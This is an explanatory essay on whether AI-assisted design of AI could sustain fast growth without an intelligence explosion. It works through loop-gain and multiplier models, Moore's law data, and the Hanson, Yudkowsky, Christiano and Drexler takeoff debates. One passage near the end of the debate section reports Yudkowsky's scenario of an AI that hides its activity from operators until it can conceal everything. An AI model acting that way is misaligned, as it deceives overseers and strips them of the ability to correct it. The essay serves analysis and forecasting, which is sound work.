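# Whether AI-assisted design of AI hardware and software could sustain fast growth without an intelligence explosion

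## What would fast progress without an intelligence explosion be?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use AI systems to help build the next ones. Suppose an engineer gives a language model the program that will train its successor and asks for a faster version. The model rewrites the program so that it needs 10 per cent less chip time. The developer can then train for about 11 per cent longer at the same cost, and the new model is slightly better at programming. The engineer gives the new model the same task, and it finds another saving. This is a feedback loop, in which better AI improves something that in turn makes AI better. Other loops run through chip design and through the revenue that pays for more chips.

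An intelligence explosion would follow if such a loop kept accelerating, with each round bringing the next one sooner or making it larger. The savings may instead become so hard to find that the loop adds almost nothing, or they may keep coming rapidly for years without accelerating in this way. The outcome depends on how large each saving is, how much it improves the next model and how long a round takes.

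### How developers build an AI system, and where AI helps

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers. In a training run, software adjusts those numbers on thousands of specialised chips until the model predicts text well, and further training then rewards it for completing tasks. Before the main run, researchers test designs, data and settings in many smaller runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Once deployed, the finished model serves customers and also helps the developer's own engineers build the next model.

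AI can help at each of these stages. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists several routes: better tools for making chips, better chip designs, cheaper or more effective training, and changes to a model's harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions. The software routes are much faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that a developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas putting a better chip to use takes years of manufacturing and construction.

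Most of the evidence on current use comes from the developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the company that makes the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of research work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust. The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster progress has become. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of progress roughly doubled over the past year.

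### How researchers measure progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though data since 2024 are scarce.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so if a new method halves that compute, efficiency doubles. According to the same economists, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This estimate covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

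Multiplying the two gives effective compute, which would grow ten- to thirteenfold a year if both growth rates held. This treats a better method as equivalent to a proportionate increase in chips, which is only approximately true.

None of these quantities directly measures what a model can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into a single score, which is easiest to interpret by comparing models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Across models, Cunningham and colleagues find a slope equivalent to about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. On that slope, the 11 per cent of extra training in the opening example would add about 0.7 of a point. If effective compute grows by the same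 percentage every year, the index rises by the same number of points every year, so "steady" progress, a straight line on an ECI chart, represents exponential growth in effective compute.

The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. According to Anthropic, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024. METR put it at "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before. Anthropic interprets this as acceleration, which it is on this measure, but other measures may not show it to the same degree.

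### Good's argument, and four ways to deny it

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he wrote, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one system designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better at design than the one before.

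Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's "unquestionably" because a machine able to improve its successor may still not set off an explosion. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the work may be limited by an input that intelligence cannot replace, such as computing power for experiments. Recent models of the process also tend to be narrower than Good's idea, because they track the efficiency of AI rather than its intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure well. Ord remarks that a runaway in such a model is strictly a "labour explosion", in which the same chips do the work of more and more researchers who are not necessarily any cleverer. He treats this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

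Someone who expects no intelligence explosion may be denying any of four claims: that capability will become infinite in finite time, that progress will speed up without outside help, that one system will suddenly leap ahead, or that one laboratory will leave the rest behind.

Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion in their mathematical models as growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Denying that this will literally happen is safe but tells us little. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; those who use such models expect them to stop fitting at some earlier point, much as exponential growth in nature bends into an S-curve. Growth before that point can still be drastic. A quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every year goes to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. It eventually exceeds any exponential, yet it is finite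 on every date. Others therefore use less demanding definitions, and two forecasters who expect the same growth can disagree about whether it is an explosion. Chan and colleagues speak of an explosion when AI compresses years of advances into months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a survey, defines it as AI building better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth". Strictly, exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so that last phrase could cover even steady progress.

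Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up, though not necessarily to infinity, even if the number of human researchers, the stock of chips and every other outside input stop growing. Progress can be fast without it. If a developer's staff and computing both triple every year, efficiency may also triple every year without accelerating, even with AI doing part of the work. Progress would then slow if the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

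A loop of AI-assisted improvement can speed up without a sudden jump by any one system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement spread over AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure, with no program rewriting itself. Thousands of small contributions from many models could add up to an acceleration that nobody can trace to one of them. Many readers instead picture a sudden jump by one system, based on Good's single machine and the "seed AI" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

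Faster progress could help one laboratory pull away from its competitors because, as Ord warns, it makes a lead of a few months worth more. If efficiency doubles every year, a laboratory six months ahead of a rival has 1.4 times the rival's efficiency; if it doubles every five weeks, the same lead amounts to a factor of more than 30. But the whole industry could accelerate together if methods spread quickly, and a laboratory with far more money could pull ahead even if growth were steady.

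### Why a slow start proves little

A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, shows that progress can start slowly and still accelerate without limit. The model assumes that AI does all the research behind faster chips, so each doubling of chip speed also doubles the researchers' speed and halves the wait for the next doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, which makes chip speed infinite at the end of year four. The table compares this process with one in which chip speed doubles every year.

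| Years elapsed | Accelerating process | Steady doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 11 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 13 |
| 3.875 | 32 | 15 |

The process heading to infinity lags behind the other for more than three and a half years, so someone who compared only their levels at year three would pick the wrong one as explosive. The explosive process is recognisable by the shrinking interval between its doublings. Real chip-making would not follow the model to its end, because each doubling has needed more labour and capital than the one before, and no factory can produce a new generation of chips within hours.

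Conversely, progress can jump suddenly without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a kernel, a low-level program that carries out a calculation on a chip, already runs at half of what the hardware allows, it can improve by at most a factor of two. An AI system might achieve that doubling in a week. The developer's effective compute would jump, perhaps by nearly as much, and then grow at its old rate from a higher level. The gain is also limited when AI can improve only part of a process. Suppose that training consists of two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by just under half, and making that step free would save only half. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. During a growth spurt, the figures can temporarily satisfy the test for self-sustaining acceleration.

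### Fading, steady and runaway growth

Growth fades when the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster than AI's help does, even if AI helps a great deal. Efficiency still rises every year, but by a smaller percentage each time. Growth is fast and steady when that percentage stays high and roughly constant for years, so that efficiency doubles at regular intervals. Growth runs away when the percentage keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last until growth reaches some limit.

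With people and chips held fixed, steady growth seems unlikely, because the feedback from AI-assisted design would have to offset the rising difficulty of research exactly. Cunningham and colleagues call this balance a "knife-edge". But people and chips have not been fixed. Feedback too weak to sustain itself, combined with growing computing power and budgets, can keep progress fast and steady for as long as those inputs keep growing. This is the more plausible form of fast growth without an explosion, and it makes the supply of chips, power and money matter as much as the models' capabilities.

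Anthropic's essay also describes three futures. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set its direction, and efficiency gains compound. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading for the second. But these futures differ mainly in who does the work, which does not determine how the pace of progress changes over time. Progress could still slow in a laboratory with no human researchers if ideas ran short.

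The same confusion surrounds "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Ord uses the term for any case in which AI contributes to better AI, even if people do almost all the work and the gains fizzle out. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* applied it to AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research. A month later, Anthropic's essay reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and said this had not happened yet. METR, in a survey of the competing usages, adds another definition, which requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Recursive self-improvement is already under way by the broadest definition but may never happen by the narrowest. Cunningham and colleagues stopped using the phrase as a technical term for this reason.

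Fast progress differs from an intelligence explosion in the strength of the feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also bases the threshold for self-amplifying improvement on feedback strength rather than on a particular level of intelligence. A convenient measure is the loop gain, which is the further percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency that an initial 1% rise eventually produces. Progress accelerates by itself once the loop gain exceeds 1. A laboratory's loop gain can be below 1 even when AI does nearly all its coding.

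## Why have some forecasters expected many small gains rather than one jump?

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky held their main debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, over how suddenly advanced AI would arrive (Dai and Crowley, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Nobody could have measured a loop gain then, so they had to reason from economic history, evolution and thought experiments. They debated again in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. In the debate, "foom" meant a sudden takeoff, in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one.

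### Hanson and the long history of tools

Hanson argued that people have always used tools to make better tools. Machine tools make the parts of better machine tools, and engineers design computers on computers, yet no toolmaker has pulled far ahead of the rest of the economy. Growth has come from many innovations, most of them modest, in firms that bought and copied one another's work. Hanson expected the same of AI. Econlib, an economics site, summarizes the view as superintelligence arriving "in a gradual and decentralized manner", with no dramatic advantage for whoever gets there first. Gradual progress and decentralized progress are separate claims, since one company could make all the progress and still make it gradually.

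Yudkowsky answered that using a tool to make a better tool is usually very weak feedback. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares it to buying a single bond. Someone who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year is $500 a year better off, but their income doesn't keep growing as it would if they reinvested the payments, which would produce exponential growth. One can tell the spender and the reinvestor apart by giving each an extra $10,000 and seeing whether their income later grows any faster.

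Yudkowsky then applied this test to chips, imagining that Intel's engineers had to work on ten-year-old computers, or received sealed computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that the doubling time of computing power, which he took to be 18 months, would change by about a month either way. But if the engineers were software running on the chips they designed, chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times faster, and progress would speed up by the same factor. In this version, computing power reaches infinity in finite time, as it does in Solomonoff's model.

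The figure for Intel was a guess, and Yudkowsky admitted that he did not work there. One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky thought Intel would link many old machines at a bearable cost, though he acknowledged that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

Another comment, evidently Hanson's because Yudkowsky answers "Robin", raised the better objection that several growth factors can encourage one another in a loop without growth accelerating. Yudkowsky agreed that most such loops would achieve little. For example, a compiler, which translates code for a machine, can optimise itself once but gains nothing from doing so again. The two still disagreed about how strong the feedback would be, which neither had measured.

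### Christiano's slightly worse AI

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the dispute, treats the AI researcher Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor, though one who still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already changing the world almost as much. By the same reasoning, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is excellent at it.

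Christiano argued that if it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that would merely transform the world, because its owner would collect six months of enormous profits. Investors with foresight would therefore fund the intermediate steps. He also expected designers to make their systems general as early as possible, even if that made them slow or expensive, so the first general systems would be weak.

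Christiano proposed a test based on world output. He predicted that a four-year period in which output doubles would end before the first one-year doubling began, and that an eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year one. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in eight years requires 9 per cent a year, in four years 19 per cent, and in one year 100 per cent. Christiano was therefore predicting that the world would spend years at the intermediate rates.

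Christiano called this "slow takeoff", which is confusing because it would count as moderate under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions. Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. The research group AI Impacts lists these definitions alongside Christiano's test. Christiano also expected an intelligence explosion, and *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him calling one "very likely". He thought growth would run away after a long and visible build-up, so his essay supports the view that there will be no sudden jump, but not the view that growth will stay under control.

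### Drexler's research without a self-improving agent

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, focused more on what would do the improving. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from how people produce AI systems, which is through research and development, a set of tasks that AI can take over one at a time. His slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, present the argument as a series of questions and answers. Research and development is "a bunch of tasks to automate", automating it leads to "recursive technology improvement", and that leads to AI services covering nearly everything people want done, including developing new services.

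In this picture, one tool might search for better network designs while others write code, prepare data or run tests. Each advance adds to the methods available for the next round of research. In a talk transcribed in EA Global's *Reframing superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said developers would "pounce" on new learning techniques and build them into a widening range of services. No program needs to rewrite itself, and an agent that did would have "no natural role" in the process. People could guide and monitor the work from outside the central loop without slowing it much.

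Drexler's account leaves room for an intelligence explosion. The heading of his report's first chapter presents automated research as the most direct path to one, and he kept that heading in his update four years later, *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He did reject Good's picture of a single machine designing its successor. In his account, growth could fade, stay steady or run away, depending on how much each round of services adds to the next.

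### Yudkowsky's reply

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answers "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage. He grants that nearly every invention has a slightly worse predecessor, but denies that the predecessor has only slightly less effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80 per cent more slowly than the Flyer. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 per cent of its ideas and carried 10 per cent of its transactions.

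Yudkowsky's main comparison is with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite. Each fission in a pile releases neutrons that may cause more fissions, and the multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions each one causes. The pile is critical when the factor is 1. Below that the reaction dies out, and above it the reaction grows. If a pile starts with 1,000 free neutrons, after 5,000 generations a factor of 0.999 leaves about 7, while a factor of 1.001 gives about 148,000. He remarks that an almost critical pile existed about an hour before the critical one. On this view, AI that is mediocre at improving AI may well come before AI that is good at it, but perhaps by only a month.

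The arithmetic is right, and small changes in design can have large effects, but how quickly those effects come depends on the length of each round. A neutron generation lasts a small fraction of a second, so thousands of them pass within minutes. If a round of AI-assisted improvement took three months, a factor of 1.001 would need about 170 years to double the size of the gains. For a sudden takeoff, the factor must rise well above 1 or the rounds must become very short. Yudkowsky expects something like this because a better AI would also be better at raising the factor, but the comparison with a nuclear pile cannot establish it.

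His second argument comes from human evolution. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the world. Natural selection shaped human ancestors to chip handaxes and outwit one another, yet the resulting brains can build nuclear power stations. Few genes can have changed in the time available, so some small changes to a mind must make it far more general, and an AI developer might stumble on one.

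Christiano had anticipated this, arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers select for it all the time, and that the qualities people work on directly tend to improve smoothly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* discusses a version of this answer based on two limits of natural selection. Natural selection cannot favour a skill because it will matter to distant descendants, and it acts on individuals, who gain much less from intelligence than groups do. Yudkowsky replied that a different process might take a smoother path, but that Christiano had given no reason to expect the particular path he described. I don't find either side's use of a single evolutionary case very strong.

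Thresholds can also lie outside the AI. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that could hide 95 per cent of its activity from its operators would have reason to do nothing suspicious, but might act once it could hide everything. He also thinks output is the wrong thing to watch, because regulation and slow adoption could keep the world economy on its usual path until very late. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, achieves little if approval takes months. He thought it plausible that the first general systems would be weak, but did not think this would limit what happens once a developer gives such a system 100 times the computing power.

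### How often technologies have jumped

Past inventions can be used to partly check these intuitions. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions to collect inventions that looked like sudden breaks. They then found data on related measures, extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate any excess represented. Suppose a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two a year. If an invention takes it to 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

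Of 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one of more than a hundred years. In 12 trends (32 per cent), a jump of more than a hundred years was also a clear break from a well-established trend. Ten events produced all of these breaks. (*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) gives the number of trends as 37.) Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit weight of explosive, but no clear jump in energy per dollar.

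The researchers went looking for jumps, so 32 per cent is a loose upper bound for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately classed 12 of 50 technologies as "big" discontinuities. For comparison, it supposes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the share 8 per cent. Large jumps are therefore uncommon but not extremely rare.

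The distribution of the jumps gives Christiano some support. Jumps of more than ten years appeared in 13 of 16 trends for features of products, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship. They appeared in only two of the six trends for how well a product does its main job, which is a small sample, and neither of those jumps exceeded a hundred years. Neither of the two AI cases had a jump of more than ten years. The first was the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The second was image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known competition in 2012, though the earlier trend there covered only two years.

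The study has a more basic limit as evidence about an intelligence explosion, because its test for jumps in level can miss changes in the rate of growth. Book production in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. The aircraft that set the 1956 airspeed record was only 19 years ahead of trend, but records then rose by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16. The tonnage of British warships shows eleven jumps when compared with the usual linear or exponential trends, but none of more than ten years when compared with a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity in finite time. A runaway process can therefore count as smooth under this test.

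### If one laboratory automated its research

If a single laboratory automated nearly all of its research and kept its best models to itself, Hanson's case for decentralised growth would weaken more than the other gradualist arguments, because the laboratory's own systems would replace many of the outside inventors it used to depend on. The laboratory would still need other firms' chips, electricity and money. Hanson's narrower point, that a loop of growth factors need not accelerate, would hold inside a laboratory as well as in a whole economy. It is also the only gradualist argument here that is directly about whether growth runs away.

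Christiano's sequence would probably hold too, since the laboratory would have mediocre automated researchers before excellent ones. His output test might fail, because it depends on somebody selling the intermediate systems widely. If the laboratory used them only for research, its automated researchers could go from mediocre to excellent while world output barely changed, and outsiders would see a sudden jump even though the staff had seen steady progress.

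Drexler's account fits such a laboratory almost exactly, where many tasks are automated and no program rewrites itself. But the account doesn't require the services to have many owners or the rounds of improvement to be slow.

### How the predictions have fared

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky claimed that events had refuted Hanson. He cited AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go; the language model GPT-3; and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He thought Hanson's approach had left people unprepared for such sharp gains and for a model as general as GPT-3. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky's own views had led to poor predictions for 2015 to 2020. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes a milder critic, who thinks that some of Hanson's forecasts have fared poorly, such as the value of hand-entered human knowledge, but that the basic economics still holds.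 Hanson looks wrong about generality, since one language model now does work that once needed many separate programs. He looks better on decentralisation, because several companies still compete at the frontier, though far fewer than his history of tools would suggest.

Christiano's test, whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, remains open. Output has not come close to doubling in four years, let alone one. The sooner powerful AI arrives, the harder the test is to pass. If output first doubled within a single year in 2031, the four-year doubling would have to begin by January 2027. Output so far is also consistent with Yudkowsky's expectation that it would stay on trend, so we cannot yet use it to distinguish between the two views.

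Drexler was largely right about the process, since AI has taken over research tasks bit by bit while people direct the work. The specialised services he expected are less common, because developers use the same general models for much of this work.

The mediocre stage has already lasted much longer than the month Yudkowsky suggested. In 2023, when GPT-4 was current, the AI blog Planned Obsolescence described researchers handing simple tasks to language models. One put off coding for six hours because ChatGPT was down. The post predicted a continuous intelligence explosion, in which people delegate more to each generation of models and each round goes faster than the last. Three years later, people still choose most of the problems. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's timing but not against his threshold, because a multiplication factor can rise slowly towards 1 for years before passing it.

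## How can feedback speed up growth without running away?

In Yudkowsky's comparison with a uranium pile, the reaction dies out when each neutron leads to less than one neutron in the next generation. An outside source of neutrons can keep it going. Suppose a source adds 1,000 neutrons every generation, and each neutron leads on average to half a neutron in the next. The pile holds 1,000 neutrons at first, then 1,500, then 1,750, and levels off at 2,000. With a factor of 0.8, it levels off at 5,000. Feedback too weak to sustain itself can therefore still multiply an outside input, though the reaction dies down soon after the source is removed.

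AI developers add outside inputs to their feedback loop every year by hiring people and buying chips. Feedback below the threshold for runaway growth multiplies the growth of those inputs in much the same way. Cunningham and colleagues give equations for calculating the size of this multiplier, starting from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

### How new ideas depend on old ones

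In the Jones model, the amount by which researchers improve a technology in a year depends on their effort and on how far the technology has already come. With R for research effort and A for algorithmic efficiency, a simple version for AI is:

yearly improvement in A = constant × R^λ × A^φ

The exponents λ and φ are elasticities, meaning that each gives the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. If λ is 0.5, 1 per cent more effort yields about 0.5 per cent more improvement, perhaps because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ combines two opposite effects of earlier discoveries, which can supply tools for making the next ones but can also use up the easy ideas.

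To keep growing at the same percentage rate, a technology that is twice as good needs improvements twice as large. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with a system that produces 20 units of output from 200 units of input. The system puts a tenth of its output back in, so its inputs grow by 1 per cent. When inputs reach 400, growth is still 1 per cent if output has doubled to 40, but it rises to 2 per cent if output has quadrupled to 80 and slows to 0.75 per cent if output has reached only 30.

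Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the same three regimes by the total elasticity of new improvement with respect to existing efficiency, which adds up every route by which greater efficiency affects further progress. With outside inputs fixed, growth fades if the total is below 1, stays steady if it is exactly 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. The simple Jones model has only the direct route, so its total is φ.

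Human population growth accelerated for a long time. On Forethought's figures, the population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues report elasticities well below 1 in individual industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have therefore needed more and more research to keep growing steadily.

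### Adding AI to the research staff

The next version of the model lets AI do some of the research. Efficiency and training compute determine capability, capability adds to research effort, and research effort raises efficiency. The strength of a route with several steps is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises research effort by 0.1 per cent, 1 per cent more efficiency raises research effort by 0.2 per cent.

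Let q be the elasticity of capability to efficiency and p the elasticity of research effort to capability. The total elasticity is then φ + λ·p·q. As long as φ is below 1, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

G = r × p × q > 1, where r = λ / (1 − φ)

Here G is the loop gain, and r is the return to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

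To see why r involves dividing by 1 − φ, suppose that λ = 1, φ = 0.5, and a laboratory suddenly doubles its research effort, which then keeps growing at its old rate. Efficiency at first grows twice as fast. Each further percentage gain becomes harder as efficiency rises above the path it would otherwise have followed, and growth slows to its old rate by the time efficiency is four times as high as on that path. One doubling of effort has produced two doublings of efficiency, so r is 2.

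If efficiency has been growing steadily, r is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put both rates at roughly threefold a year, which makes r about 1. The elasticity p is the hardest to measure, because studies of how much AI helps researchers rarely relate that help to a measured rise in capability. Capability has no natural unit, but the choice of scale does not affect G, because a scale that doubles q also halves p.

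Forethought's test for acceleration is whether r exceeds 1. The test is meant for a future in which AI does all the research, so that doubling efficiency would have about the same effect as doubling the research staff. Then p × q would be roughly 1, and G would roughly equal r. While people and experiments still account for most of the research effort, p × q may be far smaller, and the loop might not sustain itself even if r is 2 or 3.

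### Moore's law and the return to research

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. These figures are evidence that technology runs into diminishing returns, but they also imply a high r.

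An earlier version with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), gives the details for 1971 to 2014. The economists measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing the total by the wage of highly educated workers. Effort rose 18-fold, or about 6.8 per cent a year, while transistor numbers grew by a steady 35 per cent a year. Growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 18.

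Over those 43 years, transistor numbers doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort brought roughly five doublings of transistors. Dividing the growth rates (35 / 7) also gives 5. Other ways of counting research effort give different values of r, but none is near 1. For the whole industry, the narrowest count shows effort rising eightfold, which gives an r of about 7, and the broadest shows it rising 26-fold, which gives an r between 4 and 5. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise and an r of about 2.6, but this greatly overstates how fast effort grew, because Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

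Ideas become harder to find in this sense whenever φ is below 1, even if r is large. Growth per researcher fell faster in semiconductors than in the American economy as a whole, where it declined by about 5.3 per cent a year. Yet r for the whole economy is only about 0.3. The decline was faster in semiconductors because firms there expanded their research much faster, and Bloom and colleagues suggest they did so because demand for better chips made it worthwhile.

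Moore's law did not run away despite an r of about 5, presumably because better chips added too little to the effort of designing the next ones. For growth to run away with r at 5, p × q would have to exceed 0.2, so each doubling of transistors would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. Forethought also starts from an r of about 5 for chip technology, but reduces it to about 3 if human thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs to hardware research, since AI labour can directly replace only that part. It expects r to fall as the current technology approaches its physical limits.

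### How much a weak loop multiplies growth

Cunningham and colleagues focus on whether the loop can sustain itself. The following result is for a loop that cannot, and is this reference's own derivation from their equations. All growth rates are in doublings a year, so they add. Suppose outside inputs make research effort grow at rate x, training compute grows at rate t, and efficiency grows at rate a.

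Capability grows at q × (a + t), because efficiency and training compute both contribute to it. Research effort grows at x plus p times the growth of capability. Once growth has settled, efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort, so:

a = r·x + G·(a + t)

Adding t to both sides and collecting terms gives the growth of effective compute:

a + t = (r·x + t) / (1 − G)

Without feedback, effective compute would grow at r·x + t, so feedback multiplies growth by 1/(1 − G). This multiplier sums the gains from each round of the loop. If G is 0.5 and a developer gets 1 per cent more training compute, the better model eventually adds another 0.5 per cent to effective compute through more efficient algorithms. That improvement adds 0.25 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2 per cent.

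The table uses figures from Cunningham and colleagues, with r at 1, research effort tripling each year (1.6 doublings) and training compute growing 4.5-fold (2.2 doublings). The last column converts the result to points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 15 points per tenfold increase.

| Loop gain | Growth multiplied by | Doublings of effective compute a year | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
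| 0 | 1 | 3.8 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 18.8 | 85 |

Growth doesn't run away in any row of the table, but in the last row it would be extreme. At 85 points a year, developers would cover the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 in about ten weeks. Growth this fast would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, but not by Cunningham and colleagues'. Effective compute would have to grow about 450,000-fold a year, mostly through better algorithms, and it is hard to believe that enough improvements exist to sustain that for long.

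High multipliers are also sensitive to small changes in the loop gain, G. If G is 0.3, an error of 0.05 either way puts the multiplier between about 1.3 and 1.5. If G is 0.8, the same error puts it between 4 and 6.7, and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 would double the pace of progress. Growth would be fast and steady if G stayed at 0.8 for years, but there is no obvious reason for it to stay there while the models improve. Multipliers between 1 and 2 are a much safer basis for expecting steady growth.

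A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts G below 1. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If so, G is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback raises the growth rate by only 11 to 25 per cent.

In the formula, growth also depends heavily on the outside inputs. If research effort and training compute both grew half as fast, effective compute would eventually grow half as fast too, whatever the loop gain. If neither grew, the numerator would be zero and growth would fade for any G below 1. Strong feedback makes the supply of chips and people matter more in absolute terms, since a slowdown that reduces growth by one doubling a year without feedback reduces it by two when G is 0.5.

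Which inputs count as "outside" is partly a matter of definition. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for some of the extra chips and staff. That part of their growth belongs inside the loop, so G is higher and outside growth is lower than in a calculation that covers only algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in a larger version based on a network model by Tom Davidson and others. Applying the multiplier to today's growth rate would also double count, because that rate already includes some help from AI. The threefold figure for efficiency avoids most of this problem because it comes from a 2024 estimate, made before coding agents became common.

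### How long the new pace takes to arrive

The multiplier gives the pace growth eventually reaches. A simple simulation, again this reference's own working, shows how growth gets there. It keeps the same inputs, sets λ = 1 and φ = 0, and raises the loop gain from zero to a constant value in a single step. It also assumes that any improvement helps with research immediately. The figures give the growth rate of effective compute as a multiple of its rate without feedback.

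| Years since feedback began | G = 0.3 | G = 0.5 | G = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

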